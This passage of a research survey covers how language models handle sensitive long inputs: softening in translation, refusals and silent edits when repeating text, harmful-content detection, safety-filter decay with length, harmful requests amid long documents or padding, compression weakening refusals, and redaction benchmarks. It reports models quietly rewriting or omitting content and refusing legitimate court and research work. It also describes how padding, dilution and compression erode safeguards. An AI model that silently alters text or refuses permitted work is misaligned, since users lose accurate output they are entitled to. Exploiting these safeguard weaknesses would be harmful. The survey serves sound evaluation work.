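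The judges rarely flagged softening in translations, and they seldom flagged the same responses. Softening is harder to identify in summaries because they always leave something out. If a paragraph about several assaults becomes "he abused the child repeatedly", one judge may classify this as ordinary shortening and another as softening. One judge flagged 12.3% of Llama's summaries, and a manual inspection confirmed that Llama sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence. The true rate of softening is unknown because the judges agreed so little.

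Human readers have found clear softening in a simpler task, paraphrasing single sentences. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 English sentences from the web, many containing slurs or obscenities. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times without asking it to change the tone. The model openly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or 0.3%.

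Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, on a scale from 1 (formal or polite) to 4 (taboo). A negative shift in the table therefore means milder wording.

| Original sentence | Paraphrase in the same category | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
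| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

The model softened just over half of the taboo sentences into informal ones. In one case, it replaced a homophobic slur with "individual", although in a trial about an insult, that slur could be the evidence.

A paraphrase has to use different words, while a good translation uses the closest equivalent, so court translations will probably be softened less than these paraphrases. Some of the shift reflects a general tendency towards formal language, since harmless informal sentences became more formal too. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024.

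The same study helps to explain why judge models struggle with softening. Six small language models labelled the sentences and matched the experts only 35% to 52% of the time. For taboo sentences, three of the models showed about half of the experts' shift or less. Larger models may do better, but a court could not rely on an untested judge model to find softened passages.

### Text that a model replaces or cuts

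Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages word for word, a task with only one right answer. The pages had a median length of about 19,000 characters, or roughly 3,500 words. Open refusals ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, with DeepSeek's chat model in between.

These rates leave out responses that changed the text without an open refusal. Asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced a text that called the island an "inalienable part of China". Other responses offered a version with passages removed, or agreed to repeat everything and then stopped partway. Dai and colleagues do not say how common such responses were overall, but in one test they gave GPT-4.1 the page on abortion 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and failed to repeat the page the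 other 12 times.

The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, yet the model repeated many longer pages. Refusal rates also changed without announcement. GPT-4.1's rate for one group of pages about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks. A court can avoid such changes by running an open-weight model on its own computers, because the model stays the same until the court replaces it.

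A model that avoids a topic in conversation may still summarise and translate documents about it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions about politically sensitive subjects in China that DeepSeek's R1 model would not answer properly. It usually gave a stock reply favourable to China and occasionally refused. They then had R1 summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no evidence of censorship in either task.

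This does not contradict the Taiwan example, which came from a different DeepSeek model and a different task. Naseh and colleagues also defined censorship as a stock reply or a refusal, so a summary that left out one sensitive fact without saying so would not count. Their texts were political, so we can infer little from them about how models handle descriptions of sexual violence, which Llama and GPT-OSS often refused to summarise or translate.

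### From passages to whole case files

TF-RefusalBench consists of single passages, so any conclusion about whole case files is an inference. That inference is fairly safe when software splits a file into chunks, because the model then receives each disturbing passage much as it did in the benchmark. At the average translation rates, if every file contained ten passages as severe as those in the benchmark, Llama would refuse at least one passage in about 48% of files, and Gemma would add at least one disclaimer in about 95%. These figures assume that each result is independent, but passages from the same case resemble each other, so the real figures would probably be lower.

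The closest evidence on long documents comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield et al., 2026), which used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words, and in most tests software split them into chunks of at most 256 tokens. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, usually because they classed the men's accounts of violence as too graphic. The analysis left out up to 65% of what some of the men had said.

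The quality measures did not reflect the refusals. Runs with many refusals matched the human researchers' themes about as well as runs with few, because the main themes also appeared in the chunks that the models processed. For the same reason, a summary of a court file could seem complete even if the model had refused to process parts of the file. The two models had only one billion and eight billion parameters, so their refusal rate is weak evidence about the larger models in TF-RefusalBench.

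It is harder to predict what happens when a model reads a whole file in one pass. The severe passages would make up a small part of the text, which might make a refusal less likely, or a single paragraph might cause the model to refuse the entire file. The model could also write a fluent summary that leaves out the severe passages. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested none of these cases. Other experiments measure how refusals of harmful requests change as the context grows, but a court's requests are legitimate, so the results are only an indirect guide. When the file is split into chunks, software can at least record which passages the model refused and send them to a clerk, while a summary written in one pass leaves no such record.

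## Harmful content in long inputs

A court clerk needs a model that will process a description of violence without objecting, and a forum moderator needs one that picks out the threats and slurs in a long discussion. But if a user asks for help with something harmful, such as fraud, the model should decline, however long the accompanying document or history of earlier work.

Finding harmful passages and declining harmful requests are separate tasks, and doing well on one is weak evidence of doing well on the other. Researchers score the first by recall and precision, and the second by how often the model refuses or gives a safe answer.

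### Finding harmful sentences in a numbered list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested how well three small open-weight models find harmful sentences among harmless ones. They took the sentences from three collections of online posts and comments already labelled for hate speech, offensive language or toxicity (rude or hostile remarks likely to drive others out of a conversation). They gave each model randomly selected, numbered sentences and asked it to return the numbers of the harmful ones.

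The lists were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, and 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the text was harmful. The researchers also varied where the harmful sentences appeared and whether the harm was explicit or only implied. They ran each setting 128 times with different sentences. A sentence averages about 30 tokens, so a 6,000-token list held about 200 sentences, and about ten of them were harmful when the harmful share was 5%.

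For comparison, the models also judged every sentence in the collections by itself. Each cell in the table gives recall first and precision second.

| Model | Hate speech | Offensive language | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1% / 47.8% | 89.4% / 43.3% | 98.4% / 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% / 58.6% | 77.3% / 54.7% | 94.5% / 47.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.0% / 49.0% | 84.5% / 47.7% | 97.5% / 28.5% |

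Llama and Mistral missed few harmful sentences this way but flagged many harmless ones. Llama wrongly flagged about five sentences for every two toxic ones it found.

In all three collections, recall was lower when the sentences were given in a list than when they were checked one at a time, and it fell further as the lists grew longer. Precision sometimes improved, mainly in lists of 600 to 1,500 tokens. The study shows these results as curves without exact figures, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

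The models flagged roughly the right number of sentences in a list, but often the wrong ones. Suppose a list has 20 harmful sentences and the model flags 20, of which 14 are harmful. Recall and precision are both 70%. Checking the same sentences one at a time, it might flag 40 and find 18 of the 20, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 45%. Checking one at a time would probably be better for a moderator who reads every flagged sentence, but a system that deletes posts automatically would delete fewer harmless posts if it checked the whole list at once.

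Recall and precision both rose with the share of harmful sentences. The rise in precision is weak evidence of better judgment, because it would happen even if the model treated every sentence the same way as before. For example, a model that flags 90% of harmful sentences and 20% of harmless ones has a precision of 19% when 50 of 1,000 sentences are harmful (45 correct flags and 190 false ones), and 82% when 500 are harmful (450 correct and 100 false). The rise in recall is more informative, because the share of harmful sentences doesn't affect recall unless the model's judgments change.

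In another test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Recall fell again, so the models missed sentences they would have found in a shorter list. The number of harmful sentences they found was generally highest in the first third of a list and lowest in the last third, whereas older models looking for an answer do worse when it is in the middle.

Implied harm was difficult to detect even without a long list. When given sentences one at a time, half of them harmful, Qwen2.5 found 86.6% of the explicitly offensive sentences but only 59.1% of the implicitly offensive ones.

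All three models date from 2024 and have only seven or eight billion parameters, so the figures probably understate what leading models can do. The lists were also unlike real documents because their sentences were unrelated. Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that this may make the task easier, since the model has no conversation to follow. The one-at-a-time prompt had four worked examples with yes-or-no answers, while the list prompt had one example list, which may explain some of the gap in recall.

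### Separating dilution from length

Adding harmless text to an input makes it longer and also makes the harmful part a smaller share of it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated these two effects in tests of safety filters, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Companies use these filters to check users' messages to a chatbot and its replies.

Researchers inserted a harmful passage into harmless Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. In a second version, they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, so no harmless text diluted it. With Wikipedia text, the average recall of 13 filters fell from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. With copies, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%.

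By this comparison, length alone accounts for about 18 of the 51 points lost, and dilution for most of the rest. The comparison may understate the effect of length, because repeating the passage gives a filter many chances to detect it. Similar drops occurred when the surrounding text was real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese, so the problem is not specific to English Wikipedia.

The table shows the recall of five filters with Wikipedia text.

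| Filter | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

PolyGuard scored higher than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard on short inputs but almost 19 points lower at the longest length. WildGuard's score collapsed partly because about 40% of its outputs at 32,768 words were not valid verdicts, and the researchers counted these as wrong.

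Most filters remained good at recognising harmless text as safe, so their errors were mainly failures to flag harmful text. A company that looked only at false alarms would not notice the problem.

Chunking, which means splitting a text into pieces and filtering each one separately, recovered most of the loss. The pieces were 64 to 512 words long, and the whole text was flagged if the filter flagged any piece. Chen and colleagues report that chunking raised the average F1 score of six of the filters from 40.2 to 79.4 at 32,768 words. F1 combines recall and precision and is high only when both are.

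However, every extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, a harmless text of 64 pieces has a 47% chance of being flagged. As in other tasks, chunking can also miss links between distant passages.

### Harmful requests about a long document

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the second task with 1,543 cases. Each case combines web text averaging 5,424 words with an instruction that annotators wrote to provoke an unsafe answer. One instruction asks the model to rewrite a patient's symptoms so that a mild fever seems severe, for personal gain. The cases cover seven kinds of harm and six kinds of task, including summarising, rewriting and answering questions.

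An answer could count as safe without being a refusal. For example, if a document describes attacks on computer systems, an answer that repeats them to explain how to defend against them is safe. Three copies of GPT-4o mini judged the answers. One listed the risks in the instruction, one summarised the document, and one gave the verdict. The verdicts were correct for 92% of 500 test samples.

The models received each case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. The table compares the share of safe cases with the share of safe answers to the instruction alone, for six of the 16 models.

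| Model | Instruction alone | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

The safety rate fell for all 16 models when the instruction came with the document, and the rate for the instruction alone poorly predicted the rate with the document. Llama 3.1 8B matched GPT-4o on the instruction alone but scored 27 points lower with the document.

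The scoring rule exaggerates the drop because a model has two chances to fail when the document is present and only one when it is absent. If a model answers safely 80% of the time in each order, and the two results are independent, it would pass only 64% of cases.

The scoring rule could explain most, but not all, of GPT-4o's drop. The model gave two safe answers in 40.4% of cases. If it gave exactly one safe answer in every other case, 70.2% of its answers would be safe, still slightly below the 73.7% it achieved with the instruction alone. By the same calculation, at least a small drop remains for ten of the 16 models. For the other six, the scoring rule could in theory explain the whole difference, although a model is unlikely to give exactly one safe answer every time it fails.

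The comparison is also weak because many instructions ask for a summary or a rewrite, which gives the model little to work on without the document. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing four models on 400 cases with other kinds of text in place of the document. The models were least safe with the original, relevant document. Random words and unrelated documents of the same length reduced safety less, so length can't be the whole explanation.

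The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the document grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini instead became much less safe as soon as they received the 500 most relevant words, and adding more text made little difference.

Across all 16 models, the average safety rate was 46.3% for answering questions and below 30% for summarising and for rewriting. These figures apply only to instructions designed to provoke unsafe responses, so they don't mean that most summaries of sensitive documents are unsafe.

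### Plainly harmful requests and newer models

The models tested in LongSafety are old, and newer ones are much more reliable when the request is openly harmful. As a control experiment, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 openly harmful requests with different amounts of other text. On average, 100% of responses were safe with no other text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000.

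GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 72% and then 55%. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would be about 97%.

These percentages are generous because Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if the judge model gave it the highest score for carrying out the harmful request, so partial help counted as safe. The requests also came from AdvBench, a well-known 2023 set, and developers may have trained newer models to refuse very similar ones. Many LongSafety instructions are less blatant, so the two studies do not show how much safer the newer models would be on LongSafety.

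### Agents with up to 200,000 extra tokens

An agent that accepts a harmful request can use tools to act on it. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks in which agents work with simulated tools such as a search engine or a social media account. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would come from the added text rather than the task's difficulty.

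They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding unrelated to the request. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from about 80% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by about 10 points |
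| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at least halved at 200,000 tokens, but the final rate is given here as a range because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract gives a fall from about 80% to about 10%, while the results section describes the final rate as half the original, or about 40%.

Even the larger fall would not necessarily mean more harm, because an agent does harm only if it accepts a harmful request and completes it. For example, an agent that refuses 80% of harmful requests and completes 90% of those it accepts would complete 18% of all harmful requests. If its refusal rate fell to 10% but it could complete only 10% of the requests it accepted, it would complete 9%, half as many as before.

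Grok 4 Fast's results fit this pattern. Its scores on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. With 200,000 tokens of padding it scored zero even on harmless tasks, so its failure to complete harmful tasks is not evidence of caution.

A model that can still do the work at that length would lack this protection. If it also refused half as often, it would complete many more harmful requests. A study of agents therefore needs to report refusals alongside success on harmless tasks, as this one does.

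A rise in refusals is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano refused more as it became less capable, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the new refusals. A small share of refusals across the study came after the agent had begun using its tools, when an agent in a real system might already have collected information or changed something.

The test used only 44 tasks, and random tokens are an extreme kind of padding. GPT-4.1-nano scored better on harmful tasks with fiction or Wikipedia text as padding than with random tokens. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. Comparisons between models are less certain because GPT-4.1-nano judged refusals for three models, including itself, while GPT-4o judged them for GPT-5 with modified instructions.

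### Context from the agent's own earlier work

An agent's context more often contains relevant earlier work than thousands of random tokens. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a history on GPT-5.6 Terra, using 50 cybersecurity tasks. Each task had three steps: explain a flaw in a program, demonstrate that the flaw is real, and build a working attack. The agent either started every step with a fresh context or kept its context from the earlier steps.

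| Context | Model refused | Provider's filter stopped the step | Total out of 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1 | 43 | 44 |
| Carried over | 6 | 35 | 41 |

By the study's main threshold, 77 of the 150 steps were risky. The published percentages work out to 42 refusals of these steps with a fresh context and 39 with the context carried over. A difference of three in a single run could easily be due to chance.

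The carried context seems to have helped the agent a little, while refusals hardly changed. The success rate on risky steps rose by six percentage points, and the agent needed far fewer turns to attempt an attack because it could reuse its earlier work. In the padding test, by contrast, large changes in refusals came with a loss of ability.

The result is better evidence about the provider's filter than about the model, since the filter caused most of the refusals. The request was also easier to detect than in the LongGuard tests, because the earlier steps concerned the same flaw and did not surround the request with unrelated text. Saebo and colleagues call for more runs, tasks and models.

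Long conversations can weaken other safeguards even when models keep refusing harmful requests. Companies often give agents standing rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, studied such rules in 4,416 trials covering 12 models. Compliance with bans fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the 16th, while compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. Gamage's explanation is that each required action remains in the history as an example for the model to repeat, while obeying a ban leaves no such example.

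### Compressed text

Some systems compress long inputs with a second model, called an encoder, which turns the text into a smaller set of numbers that the main model reads in place of the words. Compaction, by contrast, produces a written summary. Developers train encoders to preserve the meaning of a text, and Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether compression also preserves the main model's refusals.

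The table shows how often four models refused harmful requests from the researchers' own test set and from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The researchers used an ICAE encoder with the first two models and an ARC encoder with the last two.

| Model | Own set, original text | Own set, compressed | HarmBench, original text | HarmBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 97.4% | 85.9% | 99.0% | 77.0% |
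| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 62.8% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 36.5% | 84.0% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 23.5% |

Refusals fell in every comparison, but by very different amounts. Nguyen and Lin attribute the fall to encoder training, which rewards encoders for preserving content but not for preserving whatever prompts the main model to refuse. Measurements inside two of the models support this explanation. The internal activity that normally accompanies a refusal almost disappeared when the models received the same harmful requests in compressed form.

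The researchers reversed the loss by adjusting the compressed requests to restore the missing signal. With this adjustment, Mistral 7B v0.2 refused 81.2% of harmful requests on AdvBench, compared with 20.4% without it and 62.7% with the original text. A version that mainly adjusted the parts that looked harmful left refusals of harmless requests near zero.

The study counted refusals but did not measure how useful the harmful answers were, which is a limitation of any refusal rate reported without a measure of ability. Its requests were short, and its models were small and mostly old. The researchers also compressed the whole request, whereas most systems compress only the document and leave the user's question as ordinary text. A model that can read the question directly may refuse as usual, but the study did not test this.

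## Removing personal details from documents

Before a hospital shares case notes with researchers, someone has to remove the patients' names, addresses and other personal details. This is called redaction, and the user asks for it, whereas no one requested the softening of court texts. Redaction also demands more consistency than most searches through a document. A file that still shows one of 20 mentions of a patient's name identifies the patient, whereas a moderator who finds 19 of 20 slurs has done most of the job.

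A measure called entity recall counts a detail as protected only if the system masks every occurrence of it (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*). For the patient's name, ordinary recall would be 95%, but entity recall would be zero.

### From single identifiers to whole pages

Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov (2026), in *LeakageBench*, applied the same all-or-nothing standard to whole pages, counting a page as leaked if the system missed even one identifier. They collected 500 page images from public business documents, such as invoices, emails and forms, and marked 11,954 identifiers, or about 24 per page. Of these, 4,315 were critical, meaning names, contact details, and numbers that lead to a person through an organisation's records. Most of the others were dates and organisation names.

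Missing no identifier is a demanding standard. If a system finds each identifier with 99% probability, independently of the others, it finds all 24 identifiers on a page with probability 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. Longer documents are harder still. *Redakto* (2026) describes a set of European Court of Human Rights documents that average only about 2,000 tokens but contain 86 private details each. The table shows the expected share of pages or documents with no missed identifier.

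| Recall per identifier | Page with 24 identifiers | Document with 86 identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 92% |
| 99% | 79% | 42% |
| 95% | 29% | 1% |

The 14 systems in LeakageBench did far worse than any row of this table. The next table shows five of them. The F1 score is for individual identifiers. The last two columns give the share of pages on which the system missed at least one critical identifier, under a strict and a looser rule for box placement.

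| System | F1 score, strict rule | Pages leaking, strict rule | Pages leaking, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.304 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter | 0.249 | 96.8% | 77.5% |
| Presidio | 0.137 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.090 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.044 | 100% | 95.3% |

Code Interpreter, a tool that let GPT-5.5 crop and enlarge parts of the page, almost tripled the model's F1 score. Under the strict rule, though, the share of leaking pages fell by only about two percentage points, so a company that compared only F1 scores would miss that almost every page still failed.

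Even the two best systems missed about two-thirds of the critical identifiers on an average page. With 8.6 critical identifiers per page, the formula would predict that about 0.01% of pages are clean, but about 3% were. This is probably because some pages contain only one or two critical identifiers and misses cluster on difficult pages.

### When a hidden name counts as a leak

These leakage rates depend on how closely the box each system drew around an identifier matched one drawn by hand. The researchers divided the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered together. The strict rule required a result of at least 0.75, and the looser rule at least 0.5. The rates therefore do not show how often someone could read an identifier.

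A box that is 40% larger than the reference box scores 1 / 1.4, or 0.71, and counts as a leak under the strict rule, even though it hides the whole name. The rule also passes a box that covers only the first 80% of a phone number, which scores 0.8 but leaves the last digits visible.

Badly fitting boxes account for almost all the misses by GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter. Only about 23 of the 4,315 critical identifiers had no box touching them. The model may have failed to detect more than 23, because a box meant for one detail can touch another on a crowded page. Still, it seems to have detected far more identifiers than its score reflects. The true share of unsafe pages is unknown because the study did not measure how much text stayed readable.

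In the main leakage figures, a correctly placed box counted as a miss if its label was wrong, for example if a person's name was labelled as an organisation. Removing the label requirement made little difference, as the lowest leakage rate without it was 94.5%.

Systems that first convert the image to text also depend on the accuracy of that conversion. Amazon's text recognition failed to recover 14.6% of the critical identifiers, so a detector that worked from its output did not receive the correct text for them.

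### Finding names in longer texts

Plain text avoids the problems with boxes and image quality, but a model can still miss names in it. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on transcripts of online mathematics lessons from two tutoring platforms. The dialogues averaged about 1,100 tokens on the first platform and 5,100 on the second. The table shows the share of personal details that each method found.

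| Method | Shorter dialogues | Longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B reads the whole dialogue | 40.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the whole dialogue | 77.0% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 31B, trained for the task, reads the whole dialogue | 89.1% | 47.4% |
| Small detectors suggest names, Gemma 31B reviews each one | 97.8% | 97.7% |

For the smallest model, recall fell from 54% in dialogues under 2,000 characters to 11% in those over 20,000. But length cannot be the only cause, because Gemini found 94% of the personal details in another set of even longer dialogues from the second platform. Those dialogues had more than twice as many turns containing personal details, which may have made the names easier to notice.

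In the best method, two small detectors and a set of fixed rules marked anything that might be a personal detail. Gemma then decided from context whether to redact each of the detectors' suggestions. For example, it had to keep "Riemann" in "Riemann sums" but remove it if a student had that surname. The detectors found most of the personal details, while Gemma mainly removed false alarms, raising precision on the shorter dialogues from 71% to 93%.

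Even this method would leave personal details in many files. The longer dialogues each had about 14 turns with personal details. At 97.7% recall, and assuming misses are independent, only about 71% of such dialogues would have all personal details removed.

Once any method has found a name such as "Maria Riemann", a simple program can replace every exact match in the document. It would miss nicknames, initials and misspellings, so those still need a separate check.

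### Counting identifiers is a different task

Gu (2026), in *Long Context, Less Focus*, measured "privacy performance" on much longer texts. Gu planted phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers in texts of 1,000 to 256,000 tokens, then asked models multiple-choice questions, such as how many phone numbers the text contained or which kinds of identifier appeared at least twice. The models did not have to remove the identifiers or keep them secret.

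| Model | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.3% | 56.9% | 49.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4% | 58.8% | 29.9% |

Accuracy fell with length, but it was already low at 1,000 tokens. In a separate check on passages of about 150 tokens, Qwen3-235B identified every social security number, email address, postal address and web address. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from counting and combining the identifiers rather than recognising them.

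A wrong count is therefore weak evidence of how well a model redacts. A model could mask all 34 phone numbers in a file and still miscount them, or count them correctly and leave one unmasked. The results make it plausible that redaction also gets harder in very long texts, but Zhang and colleagues' transcripts are more direct evidence.

### What people consider private

Someone has to decide which details are private before a system can find them all. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory may not be harmless in a medical record. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction on 200 documents of up to ten pages. It labels some details as mandatory to redact and others as contextual, meaning that the decision depends on who will read the document and why. The remaining text is safe and has to stay.

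The R-Score adds up how much of each mandatory detail the system redacted, then divides that total by the number of mandatory details plus penalties for mistakes elsewhere. Redacting a piece of safe text usually adds a penalty of 1, or 2 if the system redacts the entire gap between two labelled details. A contextual detail normally adds no penalty if the system redacts all or none of it, but redacting half of it adds 0.5.

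Suppose a document has ten mandatory details. A system covers eight completely and half of a ninth, redacts two harmless words in different places, and covers half of a contextual detail. Its score is 8.5 / (10 + 2 + 0.5), or 0.68.

The comparison covered 35 models, two of which turned out to be identical copies. The table shows results for five of these models and for a group of people. The people worked only on the smaller set, which left out code, logs and other technical files.

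| System | All 200 documents | 48 documents also given to people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| People, by majority vote | not tested | 0.77 |

GPT-5.4 scored higher than people, but its documents were not necessarily safe to release. People lost points mainly by redacting too much or imprecisely, which harms the document but not anyone's privacy. R-Score is also an average over details, so a system that covered 99 of 100 mandatory details and made no other mistake would score 0.99, even if the one it missed was the patient's name.

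The 85 participants redacted 89.4% of mandatory details and left 94.1% of safe text alone, so they largely agreed with the benchmark's labels. They redacted 47.7% of contextual details, for which the benchmark accepts either choice. Some participants redacted nearly all of these details and others hardly any. An organisation that uses a model for redaction therefore has to tell it which contextual details to remove, since an instruction to remove private information doesn't specify which.

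A person working alone is also an unreliable safeguard. If someone redacts 89.4% of the details that must be removed, and their misses are independent, they would fully redact a document containing ten such details only about a third of the time.

### Identification without names

A document can identify someone even after every name and number is gone. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, give the example of a company's chief financial officer whose wife works at a competitor. Removing the company's name may not help much, because a colleague would recognise the person from the job and the marriage.

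The researchers wrote 200 artificial texts of this kind from 21 templates. They tested only 20 of them for whether the text still identified the person, using Llama 3.2 3B as the judge. It classified the person as identifiable in 95% of unredacted texts, 95% of automatically redacted texts, and 100% of texts that another model had also rephrased to hide the person's identity.

With 20 texts, the difference between 95% and 100% is a single text, and the 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 20 runs from about 75% to almost 100%. The judge was also a small model that was given the correct answer and had to decide whether the text still matched that person, which is easier than working out who the person is. The test therefore supports the claim that role and relationships survive redaction, but it does not establish a precise rate.

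Oh and colleagues provide stronger evidence, from 675 court judgments and artificial online texts that mention 1,712 people. For each person, they compiled a human-checked list of details revealed in the original text, such as age, occupation and location. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to infer these details from the redacted version. Each person's protection was the percentage of listed details that Claude could not infer. Even when a system had masked over 90% of the marked details, average protection could be as low as 33%. Methods that concentrated on the main person in a text left the other people more exposed.

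Many of these details can identify a person only when combined. Oh and colleagues cite earlier estimates that sex, date of birth and postcode together single out 63% to 87% of the US population.

Pronouns and family words are enough to reveal some of these details. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, had GPT-4o-mini guess the sex of patients in 1,249 medical case descriptions after standard redaction. The model rated a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. Further editing, such as replacing "he" with "they", lowered this to 73%, so some clues remained.

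The same study shows how a harmful edit can get a high privacy score. The score measured how far a text raised the model's confidence in the true answer, and treated any fall in confidence as perfect privacy. Duong and colleagues deliberately swapped the sexes in one version, writing "she" for "he" and "husband" for "wife". This version misled the model about the sex of 74% of the patients and received the best privacy score on the medical texts. But the swap made the medical records false without removing the information. When the researchers told the model about it, the model's average confidence in the true sex rose from 25% to 77%.

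When a document describes several people, a model guessing their personal details may also confuse them. In 144 court judgments, GPT-4o-mini scored 98% on the sex of the first person named but 32% on everyone else, because it tended to guess that the others were the same sex as the first. A reader who keeps the people apart could still work out the others' sex from the same text, so the low score doesn't show that they are well protected.
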